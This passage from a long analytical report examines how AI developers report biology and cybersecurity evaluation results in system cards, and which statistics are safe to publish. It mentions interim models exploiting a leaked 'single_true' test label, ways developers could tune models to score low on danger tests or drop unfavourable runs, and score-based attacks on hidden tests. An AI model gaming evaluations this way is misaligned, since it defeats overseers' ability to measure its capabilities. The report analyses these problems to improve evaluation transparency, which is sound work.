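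The DNA-design test has 550 tasks, and a model wins a task by beating a free design program. Astra's score of 11.27% equals 62 wins. The 13.7% that OpenAI gives for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, can't come from a single run, since 75 wins make 13.6% and 76 make 13.8%. An average of two runs would explain it. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. Readers who track a score from card to card should therefore check whether the old figure has changed.

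#### What the missing details leave open

On the virus-shell test, Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the level of concern of 0.600. If the 1,100 sequences are treated as independent, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.57. The choice of sequences is therefore unlikely to explain why Astra scored below the level of concern.

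The set-up might explain this result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 on the same test, so the newer model made no progress, although it improved from 0.30 to 0.40 on the human-protein test. Either the two models are equally good at this task, or something is limiting both, as the single-answer format may have done for o1 and o3 in virology. OpenAI lists the tools it provided (Python, web search and a container with ordinary processors) but no limit on tokens or time. Anthropic stated its limits for its own version of this test and provided a graphics processor. A second OpenAI run with similar resources would show whether the container kept the models from scoring above 0.53.

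The human-protein score is the mean R² over three sets of measurements, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. A mean of 0.40 could come from three scores of 0.40, or from scores of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.10, in which case the model's predictions would be close to perfect on one set. There is no obvious reason to leave out the individual scores when there are only three.

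OpenAI also doesn't make clear which version of Astra produced some of the scores. It says at the start of the tests for the Critical threshold that it reports results from a helpful-only model in areas where it has trained its models to refuse. But for the human-protein test it gives 0.40 for "GPT-6 Astra" and 0.35 for "a new helpful-only model". The 0.40 could come from the released model or from an earlier helpful-only one. OpenAI puts the higher score in its results table, which is the cautious choice when the aim is to rule out an ability.

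In two other tests, the scoring rule is incomplete. The cell-entry test uses existing measurements of how three bat coronaviruses interact with receptor proteins from 35 mammals. That gives at most 105 virus–receptor pairs, and OpenAI doesn't state how many the model had to predict. With only three viruses, the result could depend heavily on which ones the researchers happened to have. Astra got a "composite score" of 0.42 against a level of concern of 0.75, but the description leaves out what goes into the composite.

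In the test on viruses that infect bacteria, the model assigns probabilities to the mutations that might appear next, and lower scores are better. Astra scored 13.13, and the level of concern is 9.40. If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, the gap of 3.73 means that Astra typically gave the mutations that did occur about a fortieth of the probability needed to reach that level. If the score is a total over hundreds of mutations, the same gap is trivial. The first reading is more plausible, but the system card should make clear which is correct.

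OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work on Astra gives scores that exclude refused questions, but it doesn't give refusal rates. Astra scored 61.6% on World Class Biology. If it refused a tenth of the questions, its score on the full test would be between 55% and 65%, depending on how it would have answered the ones it refused. If it refused three-tenths, the range would be 43% to 73%. Astra also scored six points below GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but the test has 96 questions, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

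According to the same summary, a helpful-only version of Astra scored a "new high" of 0.728 on evading DNA-synthesis screening, against 0.726 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without an uncertainty interval, a lead of 0.002 doesn't show which model is more capable. SecureBio also made a more informative observation, that one response was the first from any model to receive full credit on both marking criteria, although expert reviewers doubted that its plan would be efficient or reliable in practice.

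#### Where reporting has improved

In 2025, Reed and colleagues urged OpenAI to share more of the indicative thresholds it used internally. OpenAI now gives a level of concern for each of the seven biology tests in the table and, in most cases, some explanation of its source. It calls several of these levels preliminary and says they were difficult to set.

OpenAI also reports faults in its own tests. It is retiring the protein-binding test partly because some interim versions of the model worked out that exactly one of the five proteins would bind, from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true". It is retiring the DNA-design test because another program scores the designs, without laboratory measurement, so a model could score well by copying that program's mistakes. The leaked label could only have raised scores, and Astra scored 0.0%, so the leak doesn't weaken the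 finding that Astra was below the level of concern. But OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts, and no statistic would have revealed it to an outsider.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates biology tests used to assess the High threshold from those used for Critical, and puts others under "additional informational assessments". This simple grouping shows readers which results bear on which decision and meets part of STREAM's first criterion.

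### A contrast from cybersecurity

In biology, the tests for the Critical threshold produced low scores, and OpenAI has to show that these reflect real limits on the model's capabilities. In cybersecurity, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. A claim that a model has reached a threshold needs less supporting detail than a claim that it has not.

ExploitBench tests a model on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model makes five attempts to exploit each flaw. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, and the model gets full credit for a flaw if it runs code of its choice in any attempt. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

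Astra could have earned its perfect score without succeeding on every attempt. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 41% per attempt would still produce a perfect score one time in 20. The rate per attempt would be worth publishing, because an attacker may get only one chance before a defender notices. It would also help readers compare Astra with later models, since none can score above 100%.

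OpenAI doubts the perfect score for a different reason: Astra's training data may have included material about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Its description of this set omits the number of items. It describes Astra's success rate as "much higher" than GPT-5.6 Sol's and gives the figures in a chart.

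During that second test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI is disclosing to the software's maintainers. These flaws are stronger evidence than the percentage because the maintainers can confirm that they are real, and other specialists can examine them once a fix is public. When a developer claims that a model *can't* do something, outsiders have no such finding to inspect.

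The cybersecurity descriptions also contain more about grading and effort than the biology ones. On SEC-bench Pro, a public test with 183 flaws, OpenAI found that the published grading program couldn't reliably tell whether a model had exploited the intended flaw, so it added an AI agent to audit each claimed success and reported the problem to the test's maintainers. OpenAI doesn't give an error rate for the agent, which is itself an autograder. OpenAI also discusses how many tokens Astra needed and varies the reasoning effort on ExploitBench, but does neither in its descriptions of the biology tests.

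### What result would have changed the decision

Anthropic's assessments depend more on people working with the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card that accompanied those models in November 2026, quotes an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to produce a report with Mythos 5.2's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare-earth elements. (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so findings about Mythos's abilities also apply to Fable's.)

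In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Anthropic helpfully reports counts, which let readers calculate an interval. If the 16 opinions were independent, the Wilson interval for 13 of 16 would be 57% to 93%, but people on the same team presumably influenced one another, so the real uncertainty is larger.

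Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report, with this model or earlier ones, has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model seems to let people produce much more work in the time available, but not work that graders think would succeed. Both the time estimates and the feasibility scores are judgements, so their value depends on how closely the graders agreed.

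Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but asks what higher numbers would have triggered it. As Mowshowitz describes the process, each new model scores a little better and Anthropic makes a judgement based on the evidence as a whole. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions but doubts that it would give advance warning of a sudden change.

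Reed and colleagues found the same gap in all three cards from 2025. Anthropic already published thresholds for individual tests at that time, but it didn't explain how results would combine, for example whether a model that passed two tests and failed four would count as dangerous. The Astra card similarly gives separate levels of concern for the four current tests of the Critical threshold, but its descriptions of the tests don't explain what would follow if a model exceeded one level and stayed below the other three.

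A fair argument against fixed rules is that tests become outdated quickly, experts disagree about how much weight each deserves, and a developer bound to a formula might have to announce a conclusion that nobody believed. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask developers only to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. Developers could revise the set as they learn more. For example, a developer could write that a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 from any two teams would lead it to reconsider. If that happened, it could still decide against raising the risk level, but it would have to explain why.

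### Why developers leave details out

Developers omit some details, such as prompts that would help an attacker, for security reasons. Reed and colleagues suggest other reasons. Publishing questions can contaminate a test, although publishing one sample carries much less risk than publishing the whole set. Elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. Some developers may not have considered that readers would want a particular detail.

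Commercial secrecy is a reasonable explanation for leaving out prompts and software, which a competitor could copy, but a weak one for leaving out limits on tokens, hours and number of attempts. Anthropic published these limits for its virus-shell and RNA tasks, apparently without harm to its business, and a competitor learns little from knowing that an attempt ended after two hours.

Time pressure is a more convincing explanation for leaving out statistics that take a lot of work to produce. Reed and colleagues note that testing before release sometimes happens under tight time limits, and releases came quickly in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had a limited release on 26 June, according to SecureBio's report, and OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. Anthropic published four cards in under 16 weeks, for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5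 and Mythos 5.2 by early November. Recruiting 30 specialists for a baseline, or having experts re-mark several hundred answers, could easily take longer than the gap between two of those releases.

Haste also leads to mistakes in system cards. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because the original tests had been misconfigured. It recorded the correction in a public change log, which is good practice. Because scores can change, anyone who quotes one should give the date they read the card.

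But time pressure can't explain the omission of details that take little time to report. A test's item count, its marking rule, and the number and qualifications of the experts stay the same from one card to the next unless the test changes, so a developer has to write them down only once. An evaluator who has run a test several times can calculate the standard error between runs in seconds. If developers left out only what would have taken weeks to collect, most of the "No" entries under item counts and intervals in the table would disappear.

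Omissions don't always favour the developer. Google DeepMind left the experts' scores out of its Gemini card, which made its model look less worrying because readers couldn't see that it had beaten specialists. OpenAI weakened its case that its model was above the level of concern by leaving intervals out of its account of TroubleshootingBench. This pattern suggests that habit explains more of the omissions than strategy does, though outsiders can't rule out strategy in any particular case.

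### What laws and official codes require

Laws on frontier AI now require some public reporting, but in far less detail than STREAM does. The most direct is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement before or when it releases a new frontier model. It can include these in a system card. Anthropic now assesses its models under a "Frontier Compliance Framework" as well as its own voluntary policy.

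The "summary" that SB 53 requires needn't contain an item count, an interval or a baseline. A developer that wrote "the model scored below our level of concern on all four tests" would probably comply, if that was true. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That could cover knowingly presenting a score from a weakened set-up as the model's best performance, but it seems unlikely to cover merely leaving out the number of runs.

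SB 53's rule on redactions may prove more useful to readers. A developer can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore expect to learn that a section is missing. But the rule applies only to material cut from a document, not to statistics that the developer never calculated or never planned to include.

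New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither requirement covers how precisely developers report test scores.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes much closer to STREAM. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report covers how they ran and scored their evaluations, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines where those exist. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. That goes beyond STREAM's single sample question, which a developer can choose.

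Signatories publish only a summary of that report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A European regulator may therefore have the elicitation details and sample answers for a test when the public has seen only a percentage. A developer that has signed the code has already done much of the work of collecting these details and now has to decide which of them to publish.

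## Deciding which statistics are safe to publish

Developers can justify leaving almost any number out of a system card by suggesting that it might help an attacker. This argument is strong for some numbers and very weak for others.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways true information can lead to harm. Specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, can be dangerous. A general idea can also be dangerous if a capable person could work out the details. Drawing attention to something can be dangerous too, even if it is already public, because an attacker must search countless methods for one that works.

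A score like "57 out of 97" contains no instructions, so the danger of publishing test statistics comes mostly from drawing attackers' attention to particular tasks. A high score on one kind of task can show attackers what to use a model for, and the name of a category can show them which tasks experts worry about.

There is some historical evidence that drawing attention to biological weapons can cause harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Japan inferred from the public rejection of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and went on to develop its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. Both cases involved broad public statements, not detailed statistics. The Frontier Model Forum argues that reports on biology evaluations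 could also create attention hazards, but it cites no case in which one did. A developer that announces its model has reached a threshold for biological risk has also already drawn most of the attention, whether or not it publishes an item count.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise, and who kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. This limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the strain, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Withholding an AI test can likewise prevent other researchers from finding mistakes in it.

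### Three questions about each number

Before publishing a statistic, a developer can ask:

- What would an attacker learn from it?
- Could they learn the same thing by querying the released model?
- Would a coarser figure serve readers equally well?

Information helps an attacker only if it adds to what is already widely available. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the hardest pieces to find are the most hazardous to reveal. Information is also more hazardous if it can replace something the attacker lacks, such as money or skill. The hazard also depends on the kind of attacker, because a sophisticated group could probably rediscover an easy fact, but many novices could not.

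An attacker can get answers by querying a model, but querying doesn't show whether they are correct. This matters more in biology than in cybersecurity, where attackers can often test an answer themselves. A novice in biology could use a published score to judge how far to trust the model. Safeguards also limit what attackers can learn by querying. If a developer publishes the score of a helpful-only model, a version without refusals, attackers can see how much they would gain by getting past the refusals. If anyone can download the model, attackers can remove the refusals and find this out themselves.

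Information is less hazardous to publish if an attacker could find it anyway, but some hazard remains. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that each new citation of hazardous public information makes it a little more accessible to everyone. That argument concerns technical details, though, and applies much less to a standard error.

The table applies the three questions to the six kinds of statistic. Category scores and elicitation each have two rows because the answer depends on the level of detail.

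| Statistic | What an attacker would learn | Could they learn it from the model? | Would a coarser figure do? | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item count | The size of the test | No, but it is no use to them | No | Publish | Argued |
| Standard error or interval | Whether asking again is worthwhile | Yes, by asking again | No | Publish | Argued |
| Scores for broad skills | Roughly what the model is good at | Mostly, with harmless questions | These are already coarse | Publish, after checking for subtraction | Argued |
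| Scores for narrow topics or stages of an attack | Where the model's help is most reliable | Partly, since they may be unable to mark the answers | Often | Share with trusted experts | Harm argued; subtraction shown by arithmetic |
| Elicitation limits (tokens, time, attempts, staff hours) | The cost of matching the test | Yes, by spending the same | Rarely | Publish | Argued |
| Elicitation methods (prompts, ways past safeguards, training data) | How to get more from the model | Only with similar effort and skill | Yes, a general description | Withhold hazardous specifics | Evidence that methods raise scores; harm argued |
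| Expert baseline | How the model compares with specialists | No | No | Publish, but protect individuals | Harm to the public argued; risk of identifying people shown by arithmetic |
| Grader agreement | How hard the answers are to mark | No | No | Publish | Argued |

"Argued" means that the decision rests on reasoning about attackers, with no documented case either way. The evidence is strongest for elicitation methods. McCaslin and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues (2023), who found that a single technique could raise a model's benchmark scores to rival those of much larger models. An attacker would therefore gain something from a good elicitation method, but this doesn't show that anyone has taken one from a system card.

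### How little the safest statistics reveal

Item counts, intervals and agreement statistics mainly describe the test and how precisely it measures, so there is a strong case that they reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker. Evaluators in government seem to agree. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, ISED, recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and withholding details such as hazardous test items and successful methods of attack. Biosecurity experts consulted on STREAM flagged some of its criteria as sensitive, and those were changed or removed, but item counts, intervals and grader agreement all stayed in the standard. This evidence is expert judgement rather than an experiment, though the experts were looking specifically for sensitive disclosures.

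A few statistics can reveal sensitive information. An item count for each narrow topic shows which topics the test's designers thought worth testing. If a developer publishes the weights used to calculate a total score, and one stage of an attack gets half the weight, readers can infer that experts see that stage as the bottleneck. In both cases, the developer can keep the number and replace the specific label with a general one.

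Intervals can reveal how much a model gains from a second attempt, but an attacker could learn more by asking the model twice. For GPT-5.5 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the gain is probably about three percentage points.

Agreement statistics are more useful to a developer than to an attacker. A developer that knows which autograder marks a test and what kinds of wrong answer it accepts could train a model to produce such answers. Publishing overall error rates wouldn't help much with this, but publishing examples of the grader's mistakes might.

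The experts who provide a baseline need protection as well. If two specialists took a test and the developer publishes their average, each can work out the other's score. Colleagues may also recognise the only person on a panel with a rare specialism. Publishing each expert's verdict helps readers check a small panel's conclusion, but a developer should leave out an expert's field if only one or two people on the panel share it.

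### What a category profile tells an attacker

In the invented example of two models with the same total score, Model B got 23 of 24 troubleshooting questions right and 5 of 24 in each of the other groups. An attacker who saw only the total, 38 out of 96, would think the model unreliable. If they also saw the breakdown, they would know to rely on Model B for troubleshooting and look elsewhere for everything else.

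Whether publishing scores by category helps an attacker depends on how specific the categories are. A person whose experiment has failed will probably ask a model for help anyway, and can test its troubleshooting on harmless experiments first. Publishing a score for "troubleshooting" therefore reveals little, and readers need it to judge the danger. A score for one technique with one class of agent is riskier because it could direct an attacker to a specific project that the model could support.

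A category score based on many questions can reveal more than one based on a few, both to readers and to attackers. If a model gets 3 of 3 questions right on a narrow topic, the Wilson interval for its success rate is 44% to 100%, so an attacker still doesn't know whether its help is reliable. If it gets 23 of 24 right, the interval is 80% to 99%.

Meta's private test for Code World Model is a borderline case. Its questions cover three phases of an attacker's work, but Meta reported scores by answer format, not by phase. Publishing a score for each phase would probably have added little risk, because the phases are no secret and anyone can download the model and question it. But a coarser statement might have been enough. Meta could have said, if it was true, that the model was no better than the other open models in any phase. If a model did better in one phase, its developer could say so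 without naming the phase.

STREAM gives an invented example of this approach, in which a developer reports that a model's best run had seven more correct answers than its average run, mostly in the two most concerning subject categories, but doesn't name the categories. The developer thus tells readers that the extra ability is in worrying subjects without showing attackers which ones.

### Subtracting overlapping totals

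A developer can also reveal a category score without publishing it. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the developer also reports that it got 57 of 97 right when one sensitive category is excluded. Readers can subtract one result from the other to learn that the category had three questions and the model answered all of them correctly.

Statisticians call this differencing. Guidance on public bodies' statistics from the UK's Government Analysis Function gives the example of one table for children aged 0 to 4 and another for children aged 0 to 5. Subtracting the first from the second gives the number of five-year-olds, which may be small enough to identify someone.

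Publishing percentages instead of counts often gives no protection, because readers can recover the count with the same arithmetic they use to check a score. For example, if a score on 97 questions rounds to 59%, the number of correct answers must be 57.

Withholding one group's score doesn't keep it secret if the total and the other groups' scores are published. If the developer of Model B published the total of 38 and three scores of 5, anyone could calculate that the missing group had 23 correct answers. The developer would have to withhold a second group's score as well, or publish a total that excludes the hidden group.

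Overlapping totals can come from different documents. A developer might report a model's score on a whole test while an outside evaluator reports its score on a subset, or the evaluator might remove some questions between versions of the test. Ritchie (2021) points out in *Ten is the safest number that there's ever been* that nobody can prove a table safe from differencing, because that would require knowing every other table that anyone has produced or will produce from the same data.

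Subtraction works best when both totals come from the same run. If a model were as consistent as GPT-5.5 appears to be on the VCT, its number of correct answers out of 100 would typically vary by about 1.7 between runs. Subtracting one run's total from another's would then produce a typical error of about 2.4 questions, which makes the result for a three-question topic almost meaningless. If each score were an average over ten runs, the error would fall to about 0.8. Evaluators should keep repeating their tests, but when they do, they should check more carefully for results that subtraction could reveal.

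The damage also depends on which questions differ between two totals. If an evaluator removes faulty questions from many topics, readers can work out only the model's score on that mixed group. Before publishing, an evaluator can subtract each pair of overlapping totals and check what readers could learn from the difference. ISED Canada similarly recommends that evaluators who share results about attacks on safeguards analyse what readers could infer from them.

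### Repeated scores on one hidden test

Repeated scoring mainly threatens the test's validity. If a developer receives a score for every version of a model, it can tune the model to the hidden questions without seeing them. An attacker learns nothing from this, but the scores stop reflecting the capability the test was designed to measure.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on prediction contests, where the organiser hides the answers and scores each entry. The attack uses those scores and requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test with yes-or-no answers, the entrant submits many sets of random guesses and keeps those that score at least 50%. The entrant then submits the majority answer to each question among the sets they kept. On average, those sets are right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages.

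On a test of 100 questions, 20 random submissions would give a combined score of about 60%, and 200 would give about 78%. The entrant would still score 50% on new questions. Small withheld tests are especially vulnerable because the inflation grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, until the score approaches its maximum.

Rounding scores is a weak defence against this attack. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works even if the published scores are only accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. That is 10 percentage points for a 100-question test and 5.6 for the 322-question VCT, so rounding to a whole percentage makes almost no difference.

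AI developers don't usually submit lists of random guesses, but they may test one checkpoint after another. McCaslin and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025) as evidence that companies have tested multiple versions of a model to do well on particular general benchmarks. In a dangerous-capability test, developers may instead want a low score. A developer could choose the version with the lowest score, or adjust a model's training until its score fell, without removing the ability the test was meant to detect.

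Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that an ordinary confidence interval assumes the model doesn't depend on the test questions. The interval fails once a developer uses one score to decide what to try next, because the model then depends on those questions.

They also show that releasing less information limits the damage. If all the results so far can be written in b bits, there are at most 2^b possible sets of results. The chance of a misleading result is then at most 2^b times the chance for a model chosen in advance. Ten exact scores on a 100-item test carry up to 67 bits, which makes this guarantee too weak to be useful. Ten statements that a model is above or below the level of concern carry only ten bits, so the chance of a misleading result could be up to about 1,000 times higher, which a large enough test can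 allow for.

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the organiser releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This stops the entrant from exploiting small chance differences. The worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, rather than with the square root of the number itself.

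*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) finds that the Ladder still leaks information whenever it releases a new best score, and proposes releasing an estimate from resampled data instead. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds randomness to the Ladder and proves a tighter limit on the error.

The worst case may be rare in practice. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real contest and got almost the same ranking as the ordinary method, which had produced little overfitting. Entrants who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best already use their scores much as the Ladder requires.

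None of this justifies hiding a released model's score from the public. Evaluators can limit how many scores a developer receives before release, and the developer can report that number in the system card. Evaluators can also keep some questions for a single final check. Contest organisers do this with a second set of hidden answers, and SecureBio's private holdout sets can serve a similar purpose.

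### Protections from official statistics

Statistical agencies have long had to publish useful totals without revealing information about individuals. Safe Researcher Training (2025), a course on handling confidential data, teaches researchers to check tables of counts for low numbers, differencing and class disclosure. Class disclosure happens when everyone in a group shares a characteristic, as with a score of 3 out of 3, so knowing that someone is in the group reveals the characteristic. The course's remedies are setting minimum counts, hiding cells, adding noise and rounding.

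These methods protect individual people or businesses, but a developer who withholds a test is often trying to hide a pattern in the model's abilities. A larger group of results makes that pattern clearer. The methods therefore need some adaptation, and each makes the developer's claims harder to check.

**Merged groups.** Combining a narrow topic with others hides the model's score on that topic, but it can also hide the finding readers most need, as merging Model B's troubleshooting and planning questions would. Developers who merge groups for security reasons should say so. Merging may also fail to remove the disclosure risk. In a Government Analysis Function example, combining four age groups into two removed much of the detail but still left counts of one and two.

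**Minimum group sizes.** Ritchie finds an objective reason for a minimum of three people. In a group of one, the published figure belongs to that person, and in a group of two, each can work out the other's. With three, nobody can do this unless two of them cooperate. Larger minimums are mostly convention. The UK statistics office's research laboratory began using ten in 2003, partly because of simulations that have since been lost, and ten became popular elsewhere. Ritchie also found that a higher minimum can increase the risk, because it hides more cells that readers can recover from other tables.

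For expert baselines, a developer should set the minimum group size to at least three, and five or ten gives more protection. For test questions, a minimum of about 20 per group deprives readers of little useful information, since scores for smaller groups are very imprecise anyway. This minimum prevents results on single questions from leaking, but it wouldn't have hidden Model B's score of 23 out of 24.

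Rounding to the nearest five percentage points would prevent the subtraction in the earlier example from revealing the topic's score. Both totals would become 60%, and the three-question topic could have had any number of correct answers from none to three. Rounding reduces precision only slightly. The standard error of a 60% score on 100 questions is 4.9 points, and rounding raises the typical error to about 5.1. But readers could no longer check whether the exact score was arithmetically possible, or detect small differences between models on the same questions.

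Rounded figures may also fail to add up. If a model gets 12 questions right in each of four groups, each count rounds to 10 (to the nearest 5), but the total of 48 rounds to 50. Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical Disclosure Control* describes controlled rounding, which keeps the published entries consistent with their totals. Here it could give 10, 10, 15 and 15. Readers could then check the addition, though not the individual counts. A developer could also publish an exact overall score and round only the sensitive groups, as long as the total doesn't reveal those groups' exact counts.

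Some information becomes safer to publish after a delay. Population data, for example, become less risky with age because people's circumstances change. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share a model's vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Delay is less useful for category scores, since the next model will often be strong in the same areas. It also prevents readers from checking a release decision while that decision still matters. At its pace in the second half of 2026, Anthropic would publish about a dozen more system cards during a 12-month delay.

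Ritchie distinguishes two policies. Under "strong differencing", an agency tries to leave no reasonable chance that anyone could subtract one table from another, so the tables it has already published restrict what it can publish later. Under "weak differencing", it weighs the chance and harm of a disclosure against the public benefit of the table. Weak differencing suits most test statistics, because a reader has to notice that a subtraction is possible, and the result is usually harmless. A developer might reserve strong differencing for the few narrow topics where a leak could matter.

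### Who should see the withheld details

The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers are one way to decide who should see the information that a system card leaves out.

| Tier | Who sees it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, how the evaluators analysed the results, main findings, human baselines and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed analysis and interpretation, elicitation methods |
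| Private | The developer and, where necessary, evaluators or government agencies | Weaknesses of specific models, training data and private test sets |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists no revision of these preliminary tiers among its documents up to July 2026.

The case for the tiers is mainly precautionary. A developer can publish a detail later but can't take it back once it's out, and Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution. Specialists can also discuss a worrying result more fully in private. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, member companies have already shared information about concerning capabilities, including biological and cyber ones, through a confidential channel.

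The weakness is that "detailed analysis and interpretation of results" could cover much of what an outsider needs to judge a claim. The forum's members are AI companies, and it plans to extend its channel to other frontier AI companies first. Sharing a category breakdown through that channel may improve the companies' own safety work, but it does not help the public decide whether to believe them. ISED Canada's division of audiences is better in this respect because its trusted group explicitly includes independent oversight bodies.

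STREAM lets developers replace sensitive details with an independent party's attestation, but they still publish everything else it asks for. This gives readers some assurance about the missing material and discourages developers from using security as a general excuse for withholding information. However, the attestation requires a qualified outsider with access and enough time, which may be hard to arrange before a release.

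The two approaches differ most on elicitation. STREAM requires a detailed account of methods and limits for full credit, with an exception for sensitive material. The forum puts details of methods in the trusted tier, but notes that many experts wanted them public and that it found no consensus. It accepts that developers could publish the hours spent and general principles such as the use of tools. Both approaches therefore allow a developer to publish most of an elicitation budget and withhold a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards.

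The forum also allows the tier to depend on the result, which is sensible for a newly discovered vulnerability but can backfire for routine scores. If a developer publishes its score for a topic whenever the score is low and withholds it whenever it is high, attackers can infer from a missing score that the model scored high. Bostrom warns that visible attempts to hide an idea can make it look more valuable. Developers can avoid giving this signal by deciding before the test which category scores they will publish and keeping to that decision for every model.

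There is no international agreement on which statistics are safe to publish. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports on discussions among members of an international network that includes the UK, the US and the EU. They agreed that evaluators should be transparent about their methods and report uncertainty, but left open what information evaluators should withhold.

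In the meantime, a developer could use STREAM's rule to decide what to publish and the forum's tiers to decide who sees the rest. For Model B, it would publish the total, the interval, the four broad group scores, the token limits and the expert baseline. It would share any breakdown of troubleshooting by technique with a government institute or another independent body, which it would ask to say publicly whether the breakdown supports the conclusion in the system card.

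## What someone with access to the test has to confirm

A developer could make up every statistic discussed so far. More plausibly, it could calculate them honestly from a test with a faulty answer key. Outsiders can't detect either problem from the published numbers alone, so they need an attestation from someone who has seen the withheld material. In a report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum says third-party assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method and supply extra expertise. For a withheld test, the assessor has four claims to confirm.

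| Claim | What the independent party has to see | What it should state |
|---|---|---|
| The items measure the danger | The items, the rubric and the developer's account of the threat | Who read the items, how many they judged relevant, and how often they agreed |
| The answer key is right | The key and the evidence for its answers | How many answers they checked and disputed, and the score without the disputed items |
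| The developer dropped no unfavourable runs | Records of every run, including failed ones | How many runs the developer started and excluded, why, and the score with all of them |
| The numbers are true | The model's answers, the marks and the exact model version | Whether they recalculated the score, re-marked answers or ran the test themselves |

Only specialists who read the items can judge whether they measure the danger. Among the biological-risk tests in system cards, Epoch AI could clearly interpret only the benchmark results, because example questions were usually available. With a withheld test, readers get one example at best. Each specialist should judge independently, for every item, whether someone carrying out the threat would need to know the answer. Even if they all agree, they can't tell from reading the items how much a high-scoring model would help a real attacker, and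 they should say so in the attestation.

People checking an answer key should answer the questions before they look at it, because a plausible wrong answer is easy to accept. They can start with the questions where several strong models' answers differ from the key, but they also need a random sample to estimate the error rate for the whole test.

A developer can reverse a result by dropping runs, and the published figures won't show it. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 runs of the file-cleaning task, which is above the 20% threshold. A dishonest developer could have discarded eight of those successes as technical failures and reported 7 out of 38, or 18.4%, which is below the threshold. To catch this, a reviewer needs the automatic records of every job that ran on the developer's computers, not just a folder of results the developer has prepared.

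The best way to confirm a score is to run the test again on the same version of the model. A less demanding way is to compare a random sample of answers with their recorded marks. A reviewer who finds no discrepancies in 60 answers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all answers have one. The reviewer has to choose the sample, since a developer could otherwise leave out the answers it had altered.

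One organisation may not be able to confirm all four claims independently. When SecureBio runs its own virology test on an OpenAI model, OpenAI has no control over the score. But SecureBio wrote the questions, so someone else should judge whether they measure the dangerous capability and whether the answer key is right.

### A vague attestation and a specific one

Suppose a system card says, "Independent experts reviewed our biology evaluations and agreed with our conclusions." That could be true even if the experts had read only a draft of the card. They might also have agreed for reasons unrelated to the evaluations.

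An invented example of a specific attestation could read:

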